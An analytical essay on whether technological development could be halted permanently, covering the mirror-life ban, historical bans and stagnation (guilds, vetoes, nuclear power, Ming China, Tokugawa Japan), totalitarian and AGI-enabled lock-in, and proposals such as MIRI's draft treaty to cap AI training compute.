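Since then, the scientists and their supporters have tried to turn a warning into a lasting ban. They have held meetings in Paris and Manchester. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news, says that another took place in Singapore on 28 September 2026, and that analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a strategy in July to ensure that nobody ever creates mirror life. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want a ban and others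 want at least heavy restrictions. Proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA and withholding funding from work aimed at mirror organisms.

An opinion piece, Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, already treats the moratorium as a success and gives five reasons for it:

- the scientists agreed that they could not contain the harm
- no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability
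- so few people worked in the field that they could agree on a halt
- no government was racing to build a mirror organism before its rivals
- the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work

The last of these is real evidence of restraint. Kate Adamala, the lead author of the 2024 article, had been one of four principal investigators on a large American grant to research mirror cells. But the piece goes too far in suggesting that the moratorium might have failed without all five conditions. Everyone observed the 1974 moratorium while Stanford was applying for a patent, so a pause, at least a short one, can hold despite commercial interest.

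It is also too early to call the 2024 ban on mirror life a success, because nobody has yet been able to create a mirror organism. The ban will face a serious test only when some laboratory can break it, perhaps in the late 2030s, and by then many of the scientists who agreed to it may have retired.

Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds that preventing mirror life is proving difficult even though nearly everyone agrees on the aim. One difficulty is deciding which research to ban. Mirror-image molecules could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and most advocates of a ban want research on them to continue. But that research could also make a mirror organism easier to build, and companies could fund it without any interest in mirror life. Maas found that restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain development path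 with no profitable uses along the way. The path to mirror life is also long, but it may have profitable uses before anyone builds an organism.

### What makes a ban last

A ban's yearly chance of failing, like the restart rate of a general halt, depends on how many attempts are made to break it and what share of them succeed. Attempts are rare when demand is weak, substitutes are good and few groups have the ability to try. If breaches are visible, others have a chance to stop an attempt before it succeeds.

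Weak demand seems to be the main reason bans on cloning have held. A ban is fairly reliable while few people want to break it, because it needs little enforcement. But demand can grow, as it did for recombinant DNA. Few investors cared about the technology in 1973, and within a few years companies were competing to sell its products.

How easily others can detect a breach depends partly on why someone breaks the ban. A scientist who wants fame has to publish, so the world will hear about the breach, though perhaps too late. An army wants secrecy, and the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme largely hidden for almost two decades, even though an accident killed dozens of people. Companies fall in between, since they may hide their methods but eventually have to advertise a product.

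A breach of a ban matters much more if others cannot undo it once they discover it. A court could punish He Jiankui, and his experiment affected only a few children, but nobody could recall an organism that had spread around the world. Grace gives an example in which dangerous organisms escape from laboratories about once a month and better precautions halve the rate. The precautions halve the harm if escapes cause stomach aches, but they delay the end of civilisation by only about a month if a single escape is enough to destroy it.

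Substitutes can support a ban by reducing demand for the banned technology. Nuclear weapons made it easier for the United States to give up biological ones, and fertility treatment leaves few people with a reason to want a clone. But substitutes can also weaken a ban by providing another way to make the same product. Genentech's artificial gene supplied the product that the restricted experiments were meant to lead to, so a government that wanted to prevent the product would have had to prohibit that route as well, and any others that chemists later found.

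Few groups could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, when scientists agreed to pause some of them. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that such a consensus would be harder to reach today because competition and commercial pressure have grown. Gene editing is already within reach of many laboratories and fertility clinics. No group can create mirror life yet, but the number that can will only rise as long as related research continues.

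Social norms can sustain a ban even where governments do little to enforce it. AI Impacts suggests that a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics might not survive the damage to its reputation. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for failing to approve something useful. Opponents of a technology cite memorable accidents and abuses for decades afterwards. These pressures can keep a restriction in place long after the people who introduced it have gone. But norms differ between countries, and the least strict country may be able to supply the technology to everyone else.

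Maas reports that investors neglected mechanised sawmills in England for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. This belief held back the technology for longer than most real bans have. But the delay was limited to England. The Dutch were sawing timber with windmills from the 1590s.

These conditions make it hard to refute the completion conjecture with a permanent ban. A ban lasts most easily when few people want the technology or when something else can do the same job. But to be a counterexample, a ban would have to block every route to an important capability, and people would try hardest to break such a ban.

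Mirror life may be the best candidate for an exception. People could want to prevent it forever because they think it would kill them too, which is a stronger reason than disapproval. If everyone capable of creating it believed this, a ban would need little enforcement. But a ban on mirror organisms would probably not deprive humanity of any important basic capability, since mirror molecules made by other means could supply most of the benefits. Its success would therefore show only that people can permanently avoid something extremely dangerous and nearly useless.

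### From decades to permanence

Half a century is a long time for a treaty, but a halt to technological development before maturity would have to last much longer. The longest deliberate restriction in *Paths Untaken* is the Tokugawa shogunate's control of firearms in Japan, which Maas says lasted 250 years. But it covered only one country, and historians dispute how far it was a ban, since gunsmiths kept making guns under official control.

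The record on human cloning is the most favourable of the five, with about 29 years and no confirmed breach. Suppose that the yearly chance of a breach is constant and that one starts out regarding every possible rate as equally likely. After T years without a breach, the chance of another t years without one is then

T/(T + t)

By this estimate, the ban on cloning has a 50% chance of lasting another 29 years, a 3% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 0.3% chance of lasting another 10,000.

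The result depends heavily on the starting assumption, because 29 years of data is too little to correct it much. Suppose the restart rate is instead either 1% or 0.0001% a year, as in the earlier example, and both are equally likely at the start. Under the higher rate, the ban would have had a 75% chance of lasting 29 years, so its survival is only weak evidence against that rate. The probability of the lower rate rises only from 50% to 57%, and raising it to 95% would take almost 300 years without a breach.

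Ten bans that each held for 30 years would provide as much evidence as one that held for 300 years if all ten had the same chance of failing, but a ban on cloning and a ban on a profitable drug do not. The surveys also include technologies because people refrained from developing them, so adding up the records in them would make bans look more durable than they are.

The chance that a selective ban fails probably also rises over time, because research elsewhere keeps making the ban easier to break. If the yearly chance of a breach starts at 0.1% and doubles every 20 years, the ban has a 95% chance of surviving its first 29 years and an 87% chance of surviving 50, but only a 50% chance of surviving 93 and about a 0.6% chance of surviving 150. If the yearly chance stayed at 0.1%, the ban would have a 50% chance of lasting almost 700 years. Observers who had seen 29 years without a breach couldn't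 tell from that record whether the risk was constant or rising.

The rate could also fall if avoiding a technology became a custom. Grace's comparison is with Victorian clothing, which almost nobody wears in the street, although no law forbids it and some people find it more attractive. Most people would then stop thinking about the technology. But the clothing custom survives because breaking it does no damage. If one person wears a top hat to work, everyone else can go on dressing as before, whereas a single successful breach can make a forbidden technology permanently available.

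Grace warns against the opposite mistake of treating a temporary delay as worthless. A ban that holds for 50 years gives people time to develop defences, and they may discover, as the biologists of the 1970s did, that the danger was smaller than they feared. To make a ban permanent, though, its supporters would have to keep reducing the chance of a breach even as the tools for breaking it improved. They would have to do this in every country, including those that secretly broke their promise to comply.

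## How a political order could stop research everywhere

People who want to ban one technology have to keep up with progress in all the others. A political order that stopped all research would avoid this problem, but it would have to control everyone able to do research. Rulers might create such an order deliberately, or it might develop unplanned if so many groups gained the power to obstruct new technology that they blocked nearly all of it.

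### Why creative societies stagnate

In 1972 the British historian Donald Cardwell observed that no nation had been highly inventive for more than a historically short time. China under the Song dynasty, the medieval Islamic world, northern Italy and the Dutch Republic all led in some technologies and later fell behind. The economic historian Joel Mokyr calls this pattern Cardwell's law. The popular summary of the economics prize that Mokyr shared (Nobel Prize, 2025) states that before the Industrial Revolution discoveries sometimes improved people's lives, "but growth always stopped eventually".

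*The Political Economy of Technological Change* (Mokyr, 1997) attributes resistance to new technology mainly to self-interest. A new technique nearly always makes somebody worse off, even if the total gains exceed the losses. The winners could compensate the losers, but they seldom do so directly, partly because it is hard to work out who lost and how much. The losers therefore try to take the decision away from the market. A weaver who dislikes a new loom can refuse to buy one, but he can't stop his neighbour from buying one without help from a guild, a court or a parliament.

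Owners of machinery resist new machines less often than one might expect, because they can buy them too. Many Lancashire mill owners who lost money on their water-power sites made it back by investing in steam. Skilled workers can't replace their skills so easily, and an older craftsman gains little from knowing that his children will adapt.

European craft guilds began partly as training and insurance schemes. According to Mokyr, many came to fix prices, prescribe how members made their products and limit who could enter the trade. As late as 1772, the printers' guild legally prevented a member from building a better press. But when Parisian armourers tried to stop three coppersmiths from making an improved helmet in the 1560s, King Charles IX overruled them. The historian S. R. Epstein defended the guilds because they passed technical knowledge from one generation to the next.

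In *Cardwell's Law and the Political Economy of Technological Progress* (1994), Mokyr simulated a struggle between innovators and groups that try to suppress innovation. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy always ended up stagnating permanently, but a world of several competing economies did not, even if each would have stagnated alone.

Competition between societies matters more than how many there are, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a society has a 20% chance per century of falling into stagnation and can't recover without outside help. Its chance of still being creative after 1,000 years is 11%. With ten such societies that have no contact with each other, the chance that at least one is still creative is 68% after 1,000 years but only about 1% after 3,000. Having more societies only delays universal stagnation, unless creative ones can revive stagnant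 ones.

Now suppose that they can, and that in any century each economy is equally likely to be creative or stagnant. Progress would end for good only if all of them stagnated at once. With ten independent economies, that would happen about once in 100,000 years, and with two, about once in 400 years. A world government would leave only one economy, so stagnation there could end progress for good.

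Mokyr thinks rivalry helped Europe in two ways. In *Creative Forces* (1993), an essay for the magazine Reason, he argues that rulers had to tolerate inventive people because those people might emigrate or a rival might adopt their ideas. From Peter the Great to Atatürk, the rulers of conservative nations realised that they had to give such people more freedom to survive politically. In *Creativity, Diversity, and Technological Development*, Mokyr adds that original thinkers moved around the continent so freely that no single ruler could control them.

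Rivalry between states can't be the whole explanation, because India and Southeast Asia had many competing states for long periods and did not industrialise first. Domestic politics can also break up resistance, as when French revolutionaries abolished the guilds in 1791. The societies that lost their lead mostly kept improving their technology, though more slowly. Cardwell's law is therefore good evidence that rapid progress is fragile, but much weaker evidence that all development would stop under a single government.

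### Interest groups and vetoes

The economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group can defeat a much larger one. Suppose a rule earns each of 100 companies $1 million a year and costs each of 100 million people $2. The public loses twice as much as the companies gain, but each company has a good reason to lobby, while hardly anyone will go to a meeting to save $2.

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson argued that interest groups form slowly but seldom dissolve, so a stable society accumulates them. They defend existing ways of doing things, which slows the adoption of new technology. He thought this helped explain why Britain grew slowly after the Second World War while West Germany and Japan, where dictatorship and defeat had destroyed many such groups, grew fast. But West Germany and Japan were also rebuilding and catching up with American technology, which would have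 made them grow fast anyway.

Olson expected a group to be less likely to cause stagnation if its members made up a large part of society, since they would then bear much of the cost. Mokyr gives the example of Swedish and German unions, which joined coalitions to raise productivity after 1945. In India between the wars, by contrast, cotton workers blocked the use of larger spindles. On Olson's theory, a peaceful world government could endanger innovation, because narrow groups would keep accumulating and no war or revolution would remove them.

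These groups need not want to stop progress. Suppose the values of possible projects are spread evenly between zero and $100 million, and each project needs permission from n people. Each person charges the fee that earns them the most, given what the others charge. The fees then total n/(n + 1) of $100 million, and 1/(n + 1) of the projects go ahead.

| People whose permission is needed | Total fee per project | Projects that go ahead |
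|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | 50% |
| 2 | $67 million | 33% |
| 10 | $91 million | 9% |
| 100 | $99 million | 1% |

If ten people each hold one of the permissions a project needs, each earns less than a thirtieth of what a single owner of all ten would make. They would all gain if they all charged less, but if only one lowers his fee, the others can raise theirs. In this model, the most valuable projects still go ahead, so development slows but doesn't stop. It could stop if some of the permission holders refused at any price.

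Vetoes are especially hard to abolish when their holders can also veto the reform. In the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Roughly a third of the sessions between 1573 and 1763 produced no laws. Many Poles understood the problem, but any deputy could block a remedy, and Russia and Prussia wanted to keep their neighbour weak. Reformers finally abolished the veto in 1791. Within four years Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up what was left of the country. A world state would have no neighbours to exploit its paralysis, so the paralysis might last much longer.

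### Nuclear power

Many separate obstacles can together nearly stop a technology even if the national government never decides to give it up, as happened with nuclear power in the United States. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was expected to cost about $70 million when its owner announced it in the 1960s, but it eventually cost almost $6 billion. By 1983 the federal regulator required an evacuation plan, and that year the county decided that no plan could work and refused to take part in one. The state backed the county, and the plant was finished but never sold any electricity.

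The cost of building nuclear reactors rose across the United States. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares costs in 2010 dollars, excluding interest. The cheapest American reactors, begun in the late 1960s, cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity. Reactors completed after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 cost between about $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and together cost around $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion.

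Experts disagree about how far regulation explains this. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that increasingly strict rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after inflation. Regulators often changed the rules during construction, so builders had to tear out finished work. But Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) studied five decades of American cost data and found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. Utilities had also nearly stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

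Regulation probably explains a substantial part of the increase in American reactor costs, but not all of it, and comparisons with other countries don't settle how much. Lovering and colleagues found that South Korea roughly halved its costs between the 1970s and 2008, so reactors do not have to become more expensive. But Korea also built the same designs repeatedly and had steady orders, and critics pointed out that nobody had independently audited its figures. In France, a single state-owned company built most of the reactors to a few standard designs with little local obstruction, and costs still rose, though by less than in America.

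For a general halt, it matters more that nuclear power was obstructed only in some countries. China has built nearly sixty reactors and is building about as many as the rest of the world combined. American politicians have noticed, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Even during the long decline in construction, physicists and engineers kept doing nuclear research. Vetoes can stop construction more easily than they can stop people from learning how to build, though engineers learn less if they never build.

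### Closing a country by decree

A government can also stop an activity deliberately. Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming emperors sent the admiral Zheng He on seven voyages, some as far as East Africa, with fleets far larger than any in Europe. The voyages were expensive, officials resented the eunuchs who ran them, and the Mongols threatened the northern border. The court ended the voyages, and China lost the ability to build the largest ships.

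The contrast with Europe fits Mokyr's argument. Jared Diamond points out that Columbus could take his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal turned it down, whereas a Chinese admiral had only one court to ask.

However, the ban on private overseas trade was separate from the end of the voyages. The first Ming emperor imposed it in 1371, so Zheng He's fleets sailed while it was in force. Merchants kept breaking it, and stricter enforcement in the sixteenth century turned many of them into smugglers and pirates. In 1567 the government legalised much of the trade. Foreigners helped to end the closure, more by buying Chinese goods with silver than by force. British warships forced open more ports in the 1840s, two centuries after the Ming fell.

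The usual story about Japan comes from Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought firearms in 1543, Japanese armies soon used them on a huge scale, and the Tokugawa shoguns then brought gunmaking under central control and let it wither. Mokyr gives a strong version, in which the government eliminated the production and use of muskets.

Historians of Japan have shown that the shoguns controlled firearms but did not get rid of them. David Howell found that farmers kept large numbers of guns to frighten off or kill boar and deer, and that villages often had more guns than the samurai's armouries. Japanese guns changed little for two centuries mainly because the country was at peace and nobody needed better ones.

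Fear of foreigners quickly revived weapons development in Japan, which had been dormant for generations. After hearing of China's defeat by Britain, the rulers of Saga, a domain in southern Japan, used a Dutch book to build a furnace for casting iron cannon. They had it working by the early 1850s, before the American fleet arrived. Other domains bought modern rifles, and two of them, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the overthrow of the shogun in 1868. A book and the news of China's defeat were enough to restart development. Under a worldwide halt, such books might still exist, but nobody would have a more advanced neighbour to fear.

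### A government without rivals

George Orwell wrote in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that a ruling group can fall in four ways: outsiders conquer it, the masses revolt, a discontented middle group grows strong, or the rulers lose the will to govern. A world government would have no outsiders to conquer it. The other dangers would probably shrink too, because its subjects could not compare their lives with those of people elsewhere or flee abroad.

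In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was one of the main weaknesses of past totalitarian regimes. Stalin's and Mao's successors both relaxed the system they inherited. Future rulers might avoid this by living much longer, or by screening people's genes or brains for signs of disloyalty. Caplan guesses that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will appear within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He thinks the chance would be far lower if the number of independent countries did not fall.

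Even a thousand-year dictatorship would fall far short of a permanent halt, but a halt could outlast the regime that began it. Suppose a world government falls once every 300 years on average. If every successor lifted the ban on research, the ban would have practically no chance of lasting 10,000 years. If each successor had a 95% chance of keeping it, the ban would last about 6,000 years on average and have a 19% chance of lasting 10,000. Successors might keep the ban because schools had taught everyone that research was wicked, or because new rulers feared that technology would help their enemies.

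It is less clear why rulers would want to stop all research. They would benefit from better medicine and surveillance. The rulers in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* abandon most science but keep looking for new weapons and ways to read minds. North Korea develops missiles while keeping its people poor and isolated, although it has foreign enemies and a world government would not. A dictator's most obvious policy is to monopolise research, but development continues if the monopoly's laboratories keep working. Rulers would stop research completely only if they thought they had more to lose than to gain from discoveries in their own laboratories.

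The danger of technology could give a political order a reason to stop research everywhere. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom suggests that continued development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear weapon from household materials, a few murderous people could destroy many cities.

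Bostrom calls the present world "semi-anarchic" because states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will probably want to cause destruction. The two main remedies he considers are very effective preventive policing and strong global governance. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device that constantly records sound and video, computers scan the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers step in before anyone can carry out an attack.

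Bostrom proposes this policing to make further technological development safe, not to stop research. He thinks a complete and lasting end to technological development would be close to an existential catastrophe. But officers with the power to stop anyone from building a bomb could also use it to prevent people from building laboratories. Bostrom had already warned in 2013 that coordination strong enough to monitor the whole population would create its own risks of permanent stagnation under a repressive regime.

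How much monitoring a halt would need depends on how long forbidden projects take. Suppose that each year one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, starts a project that needs 20 years to succeed. If the police find half of the surviving projects each year, about one in a million succeeds, and the halt has even odds of lasting about 90 years. If they find just over 60% each year, it has even odds of lasting 10,000 years. The police could therefore miss many projects each year and still keep advanced technology from developing, as long as it takes many years of visible work. Quick improvements, such as a change a farmer makes to a plough in an afternoon, would be far harder to catch. If the regime allowed them, technology would still progress slowly, which might eventually make the large projects quicker and easier to hide.

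### Fixing the rules for good

Human institutions change because their members die, reinterpret the rules or lose interest in them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the work people can, could remove these causes of change. Machines could store a detailed description of an institution's goals without error, and AI systems could pursue those goals competently without aging. If it was unclear how the rules applied to a new case, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the system that originally interpreted them. The three conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it enough power to defend itself.

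Storing the rules would be easy. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of corruption per year, and that machines compare all the copies annually and correct any that differ from the majority. With three copies, the majority would be wrong about once every 3,400 years; with five, about once every 100,000 years; and with eleven, about once every two billion years.

Keeping many copies works only if they fail independently. If they all share a design flaw that has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a failure each year, the institution has only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, regardless of how many copies it keeps. Designers could test for flaws beforehand, but they couldn't test how the system would behave after a million years. Somebody with legitimate access might also change every copy at once. The case for lock-in is therefore much stronger for preserving information than for preserving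 an institution's behaviour.

MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, gives further reasons to expect institutions to last. Rulers might stop dying of old age, people might design successors who share their values, and a world government would face no outside competition. MacAskill also argues that new technologies have repeatedly disrupted societies, and that this will end once there is little left to discover. This last reason can't explain a halt before technological maturity, because it applies only when few discoveries remain. A regime that stopped research early would also avoid this disruption, but it would have to keep preventing discoveries that could still be made.

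Both works show how a halt might last, but neither shows that anyone would choose one. AI systems could protect a commitment to continue research just as well as a ban on it.

### Would the enforcement defeat its purpose?

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom argues that a deliberate halt faces a further difficulty, because whatever turns people against technology, spreads that attitude everywhere and makes it permanent must not itself transform the human condition. If a government used mind-control technology on everyone, or used intensive surveillance to steer humanity along a fixed path, the result might already be "posthuman". By this he means a radical change in the human condition, which need not involve altered bodies. Examples include a life expectancy above 500 years, a population above a trillion, or near-complete control over what most people see and hear.

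Mind control on that scale would probably qualify, but surveillance would not necessarily. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informers, together one for every 60 people. The same ratio worldwide would mean about 140 million people, though cameras and software could replace most of them. Such a world would be horrible to live in, but its people would still be born, work, have children and die much as people do now. If forbidden projects take decades, this much surveillance might be enough to stop most of them. East Germany's regime fell despite its surveillance, but it depended on Soviet support, and its people could escape through Hungary and watch West German television. A world government would not depend on a foreign power, and its people would have no other country to escape to or receive broadcasts from.

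Even if enforcement did make the world posthuman, this would not make it technologically mature. Bostrom's argument in *The Future of Humanity* therefore doesn't rule out permanent stagnation. It concerns whether the human condition will continue unchanged, whereas stagnation requires only that humanity never reaches maturity. A regime might use advanced AI to watch everyone and run the economy, then forbid all further progress. Its subjects would live in a world very different from ours, but physicists would have stopped work long before reaching the limits of what is possible.

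A regime that used AI to keep order would cause stagnation only if the AI could not also invent the remaining technologies. A mature civilisation need not use its capabilities, so a regime whose AI could do a thousand years of research in a month would already be mature. If it then wasted those capabilities, the outcome would be a flawed realization rather than stagnation. Research would still have stopped, though, and most of the capabilities would be unused and, strictly speaking, never obtained.

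A regime could try to stay between these limits by giving its AI systems only the skills they need for policing and administration. Recognising a laboratory takes much less ability than making discoveries in one. However, the systems would also have to recognise unfamiliar kinds of research, which requires some understanding of where that research might lead. The regime would also need to keep chip factories running to replace the systems' worn-out chips, and train people or machines to repair those factories. If it faced a new disease or ran short of some metal, it might have to choose between suffering the damage and allowing some research.

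The people and machines that maintained the system would be the most likely to restart development, because they would have the equipment and the knowledge, and nobody else would be in a good position to check how they used them.

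## The attempt to halt advanced AI as a test case

Unlike a ban on human cloning, which leaves almost all other research alone, a ban on advanced AI might hold back many other technologies, because advanced AI could do much of the research needed to develop them. If humanity can reach technological maturity only with advanced AI, a lasting ban on it would have much the same result as a general halt. It would also be easier to arrange, since governments would have to control one industry instead of every laboratory in the world.

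### Does everything else depend on AI?

Some longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, argue that without advanced AI people could probably never settle other star systems, because the task is too complex for them to manage alone. If humanity gave up advanced AI, it might live much as it does now for another 100,000 years, until an asteroid or a supervolcano killed it. The longtermists' argument gets some support from Charles Jones's growth model, in which progress slows if the number of researchers stays constant and stops if the population keeps shrinking.

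The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything any other mind could, given enough time and ordinary computers to supply speed and memory. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that specialised AI tools could provide most of what people want from more general systems.

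Deutsch's argument is about what people could do eventually, but they may never do it if their population dwindles or a disaster kills them first. Advanced AI may therefore be necessary in practice even if he is right. How necessary it is depends on how many researchers there will be and how much the permitted tools can help them.

A permanent ban on advanced AI would count against the completion conjecture even if people could discover everything else by themselves, because machines that surpass human intelligence are among the capabilities Bostrom has in mind. Genetically enhancing people would probably provide only part of what such machines could do.

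### From a six-month pause to a treaty without an end date

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training projects for six months, but none did. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on AI development above a set amount of computing until experts and policymakers were confident that developers could proceed safely.

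The institute asked for much more on 22 October 2025, when its Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, or AI vastly more capable than people. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatories, and by June 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015.

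One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the statement a demand for a global ban and not a temporary pause. However, the statement names conditions for lifting the prohibition, so it still describes a pause. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how much public support is enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book's website offers *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, under which the treaty "shall be of unlimited duration". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

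In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a related draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system.

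| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No permission needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Inspectors must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with more than 10^25 operations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports that about 30 models had passed that level by 2025, so the agreement would forbid training another system on the scale of those already in use. People could keep using the existing ones.

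To enforce the limit, governments would move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and provide about as much computing power as a well-funded university laboratory has. Running at half their top speed, they would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Governments could track new chips because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC needs.

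The agreement would also restrict research on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check the methods used in permitted training projects, because an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. If a country refused to comply, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack its facilities.

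Scher and colleagues hope that these restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, and they exempt specialised uses such as self-driving cars. But the monitoring rules in the treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would cover "every supercomputer", among other equipment. Climate scientists could presumably keep using theirs under supervision. The limits on chip research would be harder to confine to AI, because manufacturers use some of the same methods to make chips for phones and other computers.

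### Why a limit on computing power wears away

A limit on training compute gets weaker if researchers keep finding ways to train equally good systems with fewer operations. Suppose that a system needs K times the permitted compute today and that training becomes g times more efficient each year. The system then comes within the limit after

ln K / ln g

years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | System that needs 10 times the limit | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
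|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 24 years | 72 years | 145 years |
| 1.8 times | 4 years | 12 years | 23 years |
| 3 times | 2 years | 6 years | 13 years |
| 6 times | 1 year | 4 years | 8 years |

Scher and colleagues use a rate of algorithmic progress of 3 times a year. The figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of progress.

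These estimates leave out much of what developers now do after initial training, such as teaching a model to reason at length, so the overall rate of progress may be higher. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the past gain came from methods that help large models much more than small ones. If that continues, a cap that keeps models small might also slow the algorithmic progress that would weaken the cap.

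Governments could respond to better algorithms by lowering the limit, but only for a while. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, governments would have to cut the limit from 10^24 to about 10^21 operations within six years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so an ordinary home computer running at half its top speed could perform 10^21 operations in roughly one to four months. Enforcers would then have to monitor people's homes, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

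This is why the proposal would restrict research as well, although it calls such restrictions "normally a bad idea". If the restrictions cut the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.1, a system that needs 1,000 times the limit would stay out of reach for 72 years instead of six. That would require eliminating about 91% of progress, measured in doublings of efficiency. Seventy-two years would be a remarkable success for a treaty, but keeping the same system out of reach for 10,000 years would require holding the gain below 0.07% a year.

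A cap could hold forever if algorithms stopped improving before they made it possible to build dangerous systems under it. The human brain is a reason to doubt that they would. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that about 10^15 operations per second are probably enough to match a brain. At that rate, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, which is the proposed limit. The comparison is rough, because Carlsmith's range spans a factor of 10,000 and the count leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before birth. Still, it suggests that a machine could learn to think as well as a person without exceeding the cap.

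AI systems could also do the forbidden research themselves. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement mainly to prevent new training, and warned that stricter controls would be necessary if existing systems could automate much of AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is uncertain because it relies on ratings by the company's own models. If it is roughly right, a government that adopted the agreement now would also have to monitor how people used existing models.

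### Why rivals find it hard to stop

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, call a lasting ban on AI research a "cultural plateau" and ask what could make one hold for thousands of years. They see three obstacles: people disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, governments and companies want its benefits, and developers are in a race that none of them can stop alone.

A simple model shows how the first obstacle affects the third. Suppose that building advanced AI brings disaster to everyone with probability p and otherwise gives the builder an advantage worth W. If the disaster would cost that country D, and a world where nobody builds the system counts as zero, a country that breaks the ban can expect

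(1 − p)W − pD

If p, the chance of disaster, is 10%, a country expects to gain by cheating unless it thinks the harm from disaster would be more than nine times the benefit of winning. At 50%, it expects to gain only if it thinks the benefit would be greater than the harm.

MIRI holds that nobody has an interest in building superhuman machines that go rogue, so governments that shared this fear would mainly need assurance that their rivals had stopped too. Bostrom thinks an agreement could create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the others do. Who is right depends on what governments believe about p and D, and inspections matter far more if they think the danger is small.

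A country that stopped alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped as well but nobody enforced a halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

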